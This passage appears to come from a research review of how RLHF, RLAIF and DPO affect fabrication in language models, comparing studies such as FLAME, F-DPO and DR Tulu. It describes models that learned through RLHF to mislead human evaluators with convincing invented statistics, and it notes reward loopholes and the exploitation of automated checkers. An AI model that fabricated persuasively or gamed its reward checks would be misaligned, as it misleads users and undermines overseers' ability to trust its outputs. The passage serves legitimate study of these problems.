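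Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and supervised fine-tuning contributed the most to the fall. That seems to agree with Naboulsi's result, but the supervised stage was different here. The models learned to imitate the answers that people had chosen in the comparisons, so human preferences were already part of the training. If raters had picked answers with confident falsehoods, the models would have copied them. The study therefore doesn't rule out that the raters' choices contributed to the fall in accuracy at that stage.

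Ivison and colleagues got the opposite result with human data from the same source. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, on 14 preference datasets. Training on the full HH dataset raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 65.6, and most of the other datasets raised it too. However, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO lowered a multiple-choice TruthfulQA score.

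The difference may come from the starting point. Li and colleagues' models went straight from predicting text to imitating the HH answers, which earlier, weaker chatbots had written, while Tülu 2 had already learned from better examples how to answer questions and was also larger. Whatever the reason, training on human preferences does not always make a model less truthful.

TruthfulQA is also a poor test of fabrication. A model can learn to avoid popular myths by becoming more cautious or critical in tone, and still invent a book title. In the multiple-choice version, it cannot invent anything. On Ivison and colleagues' separate test of factual knowledge, no preference dataset changed the score by more than about a point, which suggests that preference training changes how models answer much more than what they know.

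### Training that makes fabrications more convincing

Preference training might make fabricated details harder to notice without changing how many there are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people got worse at judging a model's answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for each answer. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, they rewarded a second model for writing code that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people check programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge each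 program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones. The people weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

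Fabrication was part of the reason. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the inventions more convincing after training, whereas earlier ones were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Wen and colleagues describe such cases without counting them, so we don't know whether fabrication became more common.

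In the worked example's terms, training had lowered the detection rate. This could be a problem for developers who collect new preference data from a model already trained with RLHF. If its remaining fabrications are the ones human raters miss, the raters will reward them even more in the next round.

### The dispute over the experiment

Other researchers later examined the study's code and argued that its set-up made this outcome very likely. In the reading task, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The chatbot was given only about the first 480 tokens during training, although the passages averaged around 5,000. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, its answer was no for more than 86% of them. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly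 and can raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to over 70%, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50% instead of falling as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original set-up. So the original result seems to have depended on the older model or the prompts as well as the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

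Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose. People with limited time can't check every claim against a long article, and the team used a reward model without access to the passage to imitate them. They added that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they never trained or prompted the model to deceive anyone.

The critics are right that the study is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions the model can answer. But the artificial situation they describe, in which the model lacks the information and the rater can't check, is very close to what happens when a chatbot without search answers a question about something obscure. The experiment is therefore more relevant to fabricated details than the dispute might suggest, though it doesn't show how large the effect is in normal training. Giving both the model and the rater the source apparently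 removed most of the incentive to bluff.

### Human and AI preferences compared

There is very little direct evidence on whether RLHF or RLAIF causes more fabrication. Three comparisons are worth discussing, but all of them used small or old models, and none counted invented details in long answers.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) offers the cleanest comparison because it used the same pairs of Reddit post summaries for both kinds of rater. People had already judged the pairs, and PaLM 2, then Google's main language model, judged them again. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of choices, then used each reward model to train a small version of PaLM 2. When people compared the two resulting models' summaries directly, each model won about half the time.

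The researchers read the summaries and noticed that the model trained on human preferences sometimes hallucinated where the model trained on AI preferences didn't. One of its summaries said a post's author was 20 years old, which the post neither stated nor implied. But when people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written them, the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant.

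Seventy examples are too few to rule out a real difference. Even if one model had hallucinated in 20% of its summaries and the other in 10%, a simple count over 70 examples would usually fail to show it. But PaLM 2 agreed with 78% of the choices that people had felt sure about, so the two reward models learned from broadly similar data, which left little room for a difference. The AI judge could also read the post, so the comparison tests raters with access to the source.

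The other comparisons come from Ivison and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, who each used DPO to train one model on different preference datasets. In the table, higher is better for TruthfulQA, and lower is better for the other two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Measure and data | Before DPO | After human choices | After AI choices |
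|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, AlpacaFarm (Ivison and colleagues) | 56.6 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| TruthfulQA, HH and UltraFeedback (Ivison and colleagues) | 56.6 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Confident wrong answers, HH and UltraFeedback (Huang and colleagues) | 1,615 | 1,718 | 1,630 |
| Calibration error, HH and UltraFeedback (Huang and colleagues) | 0.357 | 0.362 | 0.377 |

Training on AI choices did better than training on human choices in the first three rows and worse in the last. Huang and colleagues' model made 103 additional confident errors after training on the human data and 15 after training on the AI data. However, its confidence matched its accuracy less well after the AI training.

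These differences shouldn't be attributed to the raters, because HH and UltraFeedback also contain different questions and answers from different models. HH has a lot of casual conversation and requests that a chatbot should refuse, while UltraFeedback is closer to ordinary questions and instructions. Replacing HH's human raters with AI judges might change very little.

AlpacaFarm comes closer to changing only the rater, because it has one set of choices made by people and another made by GPT-4. But the GPT-4 set was about twice as large (19,465 choices against 9,686), and the TruthfulQA scores differed by only 1.6 points. The amount of data can make a bigger difference than that. Training on all 158,530 HH comparisons raised the score to 65.6, but training on only 60,908 of them, as Ivison and colleagues also did, raised it only to 60.0.

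What the raters had to judge may also matter more than whether they were human or AI. For HelpSteer, another human dataset, people scored each answer on several separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. HelpSteer has slightly fewer examples than AlpacaFarm's human set, yet training on it raised the TruthfulQA score to 60.3, while training on AlpacaFarm's human choices left it at 56.1. UltraFeedback's AI ratings also worked a little better when the researchers averaged the scores for separate qualities (69.3) than when they used the overall score (67.6). The questions and answers in HelpSteer and AlpacaFarm differ too, so this isn't a clean test either. But the gap between these two human datasets is more than twice the gap between people and GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm.

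## Preference signals designed to penalise unsupported claims

Developers can also change what the ratings reward. In the worked example, inventing a detail raises the expected rating whenever the rater catches less than c / (c + d) of inventions, where c is the credit for a missed invention and d is the penalty for a caught one. A developer can therefore help raters catch more inventions, increase the penalty for those they catch, or stop giving credit for details that nobody has checked. Most attempts since 2024 have used AI raters, because checking every claim by hand is too slow to produce training data in bulk.

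### Separate preference pairs for factuality

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed how an ordinary preference signal can add false claims. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had the model judge its own answers to other instructions and used DPO to train it on its choices. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the DPO-trained version to the earlier one 73% of the time. The DPO-trained version also wrote answers that were 64% longer, and its biographies each contained about 12 more claims than before, about eight of them false.

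Training a model to prefer the more accurate of two answers can make it less accurate. In a pilot with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model wrote the chosen biographies using retrieved documents and the rejected ones without them. On average, 55% of the facts in the chosen biographies were correct, against 39% in the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the share of correct facts in the biographies the model wrote unaided fell from 36% to 24%. The researchers think the chosen biographies contained facts the model had not learned, so the training taught it to write specifics it couldn't support. Accuracy rose slightly, from 38% to 42%, when the model wrote both biographies in each pair unaided and a fact-checking program chose between them.

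So a rater can favour the more accurate answer and still teach a model to fabricate. The winning answer also has to be one the model could have written from what it knows. FLAME builds this into both stages of training:

1. The model sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.
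2. For supervised fine-tuning, the factual instructions get answers sampled from the original model. The others keep their human-written answers.
3. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each new instruction and judges how well they follow it. These judgments supply the ordinary preference pairs.
4. For factual instructions, a separate AI rater splits each of the same answers into single facts and checks them against retrieved text. The answer with the largest share of correct facts beats the one with the smallest. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point, on a five-point scale, in how well they follow the instruction.
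5. DPO uses both kinds of pairs.

The resulting model was about as helpful as the ordinary one, winning 51.2% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval. The share of correct facts rose from 42.3% to 47.9% in biographies and from 41.6% to 48.7% on AlpacaEval's factual questions. When the researchers used only the factuality pairs, after ordinary fine-tuning, the model won 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

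Lin and colleagues partly blame the ordinary preference signal's use of a single score for everything that makes an answer good. But in one of their own tests, adding the factuality score to the instruction-following score and choosing winners by the total worked about as well as keeping separate pairs for each. The ordinary signal probably failed more because nobody had checked the facts than because it combined everything into one number.

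### Reversing bad choices and raising the penalty

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* describes F-DPO, a method that corrects existing preference data. It labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the chosen answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them.

F-DPO also changes the training formula. Let m be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, measured in log-probabilities. Ordinary DPO minimises

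−log σ(β × m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and F-DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (m − λ × Δh))

Here Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer has a hallucination and 0 otherwise, so the formula changes only for pairs that differ in factuality. The researchers set λ to 100 for their main results.

The extra term mainly makes each pair's push on training last longer. That push is proportional to 1 minus the σ term. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, this value starts at 0.5 in ordinary DPO and at almost 1 in F-DPO. When m reaches 30, it has fallen to about 0.05 in ordinary DPO but is still almost 1 in F-DPO.

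The preference pairs came from the Skywork collection. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, under instructions to count anything unsupported, unverifiable or even vague as a hallucination. A language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. In 20,000 of the final 45,000 pairs, only the rejected answer had a hallucination.

They trained seven models and tested them on held-out questions from the same data. GPT-4o mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

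| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, though it left the smallest Gemma model slightly worse than before training.

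Reversing bad choices was often not enough. For Qwen3 8B, it lowered the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the extra term alone lowered it to 15.0%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the two changes helped about equally. An ordinary preference pair records which answer won but not whether the losing answer contained a fabrication, so training can't treat a fabrication as worse than a dull paragraph. The extra term adds that information, but it also makes training more forceful overall, which may account for some of the gain.

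### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar subjects

An AI rater that can't check a claim still has to give it a score. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied models in this position and found that a fine-tuned model facing an unfamiliar subject gives the kind of response that worked for the unfamiliar examples in its training.

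One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model on trivia questions. The model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for saying "I don't know", it guessed at questions it couldn't answer. When "I don't know" carried no penalty, the model said it more often as the questions became less familiar. Raters who penalise an admission of ignorance as heavily as a wrong answer therefore teach the model to guess, even if they catch every wrong answer.

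If most of the answers a reward model couldn't verify during training had high scores, it will give high scores to other answers it can't verify, including invented ones. This can easily happen when a stronger model wrote the training answers, because many of its claims will be true but unknown to the reward model.

Kang and colleagues tested this by building two reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained the standard one on answers by GPT-3.5, and the other, which they call conservative, on answers by Llama 2 itself. They scored both sets of answers with FActScore, a program that checks single facts against reference text, adding 2 points for each correct fact and subtracting 3 for each incorrect one. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the conservative reward model learned to predict low scores on those subjects.

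With these values, the threshold c / (c + d) is 2/5, so inventing facts pays if the reward model catches fewer than 40% of them. The standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one didn't. The researchers then used each to train a chatbot. The table shows the share of facts that were true:

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
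| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models used the same prompts and fact-checker, so the difference came from the source of the answers they were trained on. A developer could therefore collect careful ratings and still get a reward model that scores invented claims too highly. Avoiding this requires scoring new answers from the reward model's own base model, because existing preference data won't work. The method is also crude, because a conservative reward model will tend to underrate true answers about obscure subjects, which it can't distinguish from invented ones.

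### Scoring each claim against its citation

A rater with access to the source can check a claim against it instead of relying on familiarity. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and research papers, then writes a report citing specific snippets of the retrieved text. Part of the model's reward depended on a check of those citations.

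The system splits the report into claims, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each cited claim two scores. The support score r is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The relevance score p is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets p = 1, and its r is 1 if it doesn't need a citation and 0 if it does. The two combine into

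f = 2 × r × p / (r + p)

with f set to 0 when both are 0. The citation reward is then

0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a real snippet)

Suppose a report on a new tram line makes these four claims:

| Claim | What the cited snippet contains | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2019 | The opening date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It cost €300 million, paid by the city | The cost, but not who paid | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
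| It carries 41,000 passengers a day | A description of the line, with no passenger figures | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It cut car traffic by 12% | No citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average f is 0.42 and all three citations point to real snippets, so the reward is 0.65. If the passenger claim cited a snippet that didn't exist, the reward would fall to 0.52. If the model left out the last two claims, the reward would rise to 0.90. Under this reward, a claim with an irrelevant citation gets no credit for its content, whereas voters on Search Arena gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

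The formula also has loopholes. A report containing only the opening date would score a perfect 1. Adding four general remarks that need no citation would raise the original report's score from 0.65 to about 0.83, even though both unsupported figures would remain.

Most of DR Tulu's reward comes from criteria written for each question, including whether the report is complete. A language model writes the criteria after searching the web, and adds more during training as it compares reports. A vague criterion, such as "discuss benchmarks", can reward fabrication, because invented benchmarks satisfy it as well as real ones. A criterion that names the benchmarks avoids this problem. When a model wrote criteria without searching, 22% were this specific, compared with 56% when it searched first.

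On a test with scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision, roughly the quality of the citations given, from 65.3 to 90.5. Citation recall, which measures whether claims have the support they need, rose from 51.6 to 71.6. It isn't clear how much the citation reward contributed, since the main training run used it only for the first 650 steps. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 with and without the reward. After another 650 steps, the two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7 on the same test, which includes citation quality. The reward may still have mattered early on, since both versions had already trained with it.

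### Telling raters that invented references are severe errors

The easiest change is to the raters' instructions. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained models to answer questions in keeping with Islamic ethical and legal traditions, then had three senior scholars compare the answers. The scholars' guidelines put factual correctness first among six criteria. They also listed "critical errors" that typically outweigh an answer's merits, including fabricated references, invented quotations, non-existent studies and made-up statistics. If both answers contained such errors, the scholars could mark "Both Fail" instead of having to pick a winner or declare a tie.

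In the worked example, a rule like this raises the penalty, d, which can compensate for a low detection rate but not for a rate of zero. If a rater catches one invention in ten, fabrication is a losing strategy only when the penalty is more than nine times the credit. If the rater catches one in two, the penalty only has to exceed the credit.

The study can't show whether the rule worked, because every scholar had the same guidelines. Longer answers still tended to win. The model trained on the project's example answers wrote 340 words on average, against 152 for the baseline, and it won 51% of the judgments to the baseline's 14%. The guidelines asked for completeness, so some of those wins may have been fair. The scholars also applied the standards very differently. On the same 150 pairs, one marked "Both Fail" 32% of the time, and the other two about 5% and 6%. The label also covered other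 serious faults, so these rates don't directly measure how the scholars treated fabrications.

In a small test, Hou and colleagues added a sentence to their AI judges' prompt warning against favouring longer answers, and at least 97% of the choices stayed the same. This gives little reason to expect instructions alone to work. A rule against invented references would probably be even harder to follow, because a judge can't tell whether a reference exists just by reading the answer, as it can with length.

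Even if raters follow such a rule, a reward model may fail to learn it from their choices, as seems to have happened with LLaVA.

A severe penalty also requires a precise definition of fabrication, or raters will punish typing errors too. Naboulsi wrote one for the AI judge that checked citations. A reference counts as fabricated if its DOI leads to a different work or its author list belongs to another real paper. A dead DOI doesn't count as fabrication if the title, author and year identify a real work. When the judge has no positive evidence either way, it has to answer "unverifiable". These rules protect honest answers with small mistakes, but they miss some fabrications.

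### Whether models just say less

A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims of any kind, as the tram example showed. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to count true and false claims separately, because the percentage correct would improve either way. Lin and colleagues did this with FActScore. The table shows the average number of true and false facts per answer, and how often each version of Llama 2 70B beat the one trained on ordinary pairs on AlpacaEval:

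| Training | Wins | Biographies (true / false) | Factual AlpacaEval questions (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| Plus ordinary pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| Plus factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| Plus both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| Full FLAME method | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 |

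The objection holds for the version trained only on factuality pairs. Its average biography had 11 fewer false facts than with ordinary pairs, but also five fewer true ones. The full method produced 6.5 fewer false facts and 1.3 more true ones than ordinary pairs did. So a trade-off exists, but ordinary preference training left room to improve both.

FLAME seems to have made the model less detailed mainly where its knowledge was limited. The version trained on ordinary pairs wrote a detailed biography of the actor Marianne McAndrew that contained many errors, while the FLAME version wrote a short one. Both versions wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a better-known actor.

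Even so, the FLAME biographies still contained more false facts than true ones. After FLAME's own fine-tuning but before DPO, they averaged 19.9 true facts and 19.5 false ones. DPO then added six true facts and nine false ones, even though the preference data included the factuality pairs. In this test, the new signal made preference training less harmful to accuracy, but not beneficial. On AlpacaEval's factual questions, however, DPO added nearly six true facts and removed about two false ones.

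Chatbots trained with the conservative reward models produced at least as many true facts as those with only supervised fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. They produced about as many true facts as chatbots trained with the standard reward model. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the fine-tuned chatbot described a furry yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The chatbot trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is not quite right but contains much less invented detail.

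The F-DPO study measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval but didn't count claims. After training, scores for six of the seven models stayed the same or rose slightly. The score for Qwen3 8B, which had the largest drop in hallucinations on the held-out questions, fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10.

### Whether models just satisfy the checker

Automated checkers produced the main results for FLAME, F-DPO, the conservative reward models and DR Tulu, so the trained models might have learned to write false claims that such checkers accept. This is a particular concern for F-DPO because GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. On a sample of answers, its factuality scores correlated well with human ratings (0.8), but it could still have made the same mistakes in labelling and scoring.

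GPT-4o mini's factuality score also depended on more than factual accuracy. In one published example, a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO mostly repeated the request, and GPT-4o mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal activity. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the improvement on the held-out questions may therefore reflect more refusals. Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate fell by four-fifths on those questions but rose from 1.7% to 3.0% on AlpacaEval, although the low starting rate left little room for improvement.

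F-DPO also raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%. This test didn't depend on GPT-4o mini, so it's unlikely that the model learned only to write answers that GPT-4o mini rates highly. But a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model invents fewer details when it writes freely.

DR Tulu's citation results are more convincing on this point because different models judged training (GPT-4.1 mini) and testing (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The researchers found other signs that a model can exploit the reward. For example, copying retrieved text word for word raises citation precision without improving the report, though they note that the evolving criteria can penalise this. A version that started reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on outside tests than the version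 with fine-tuning.
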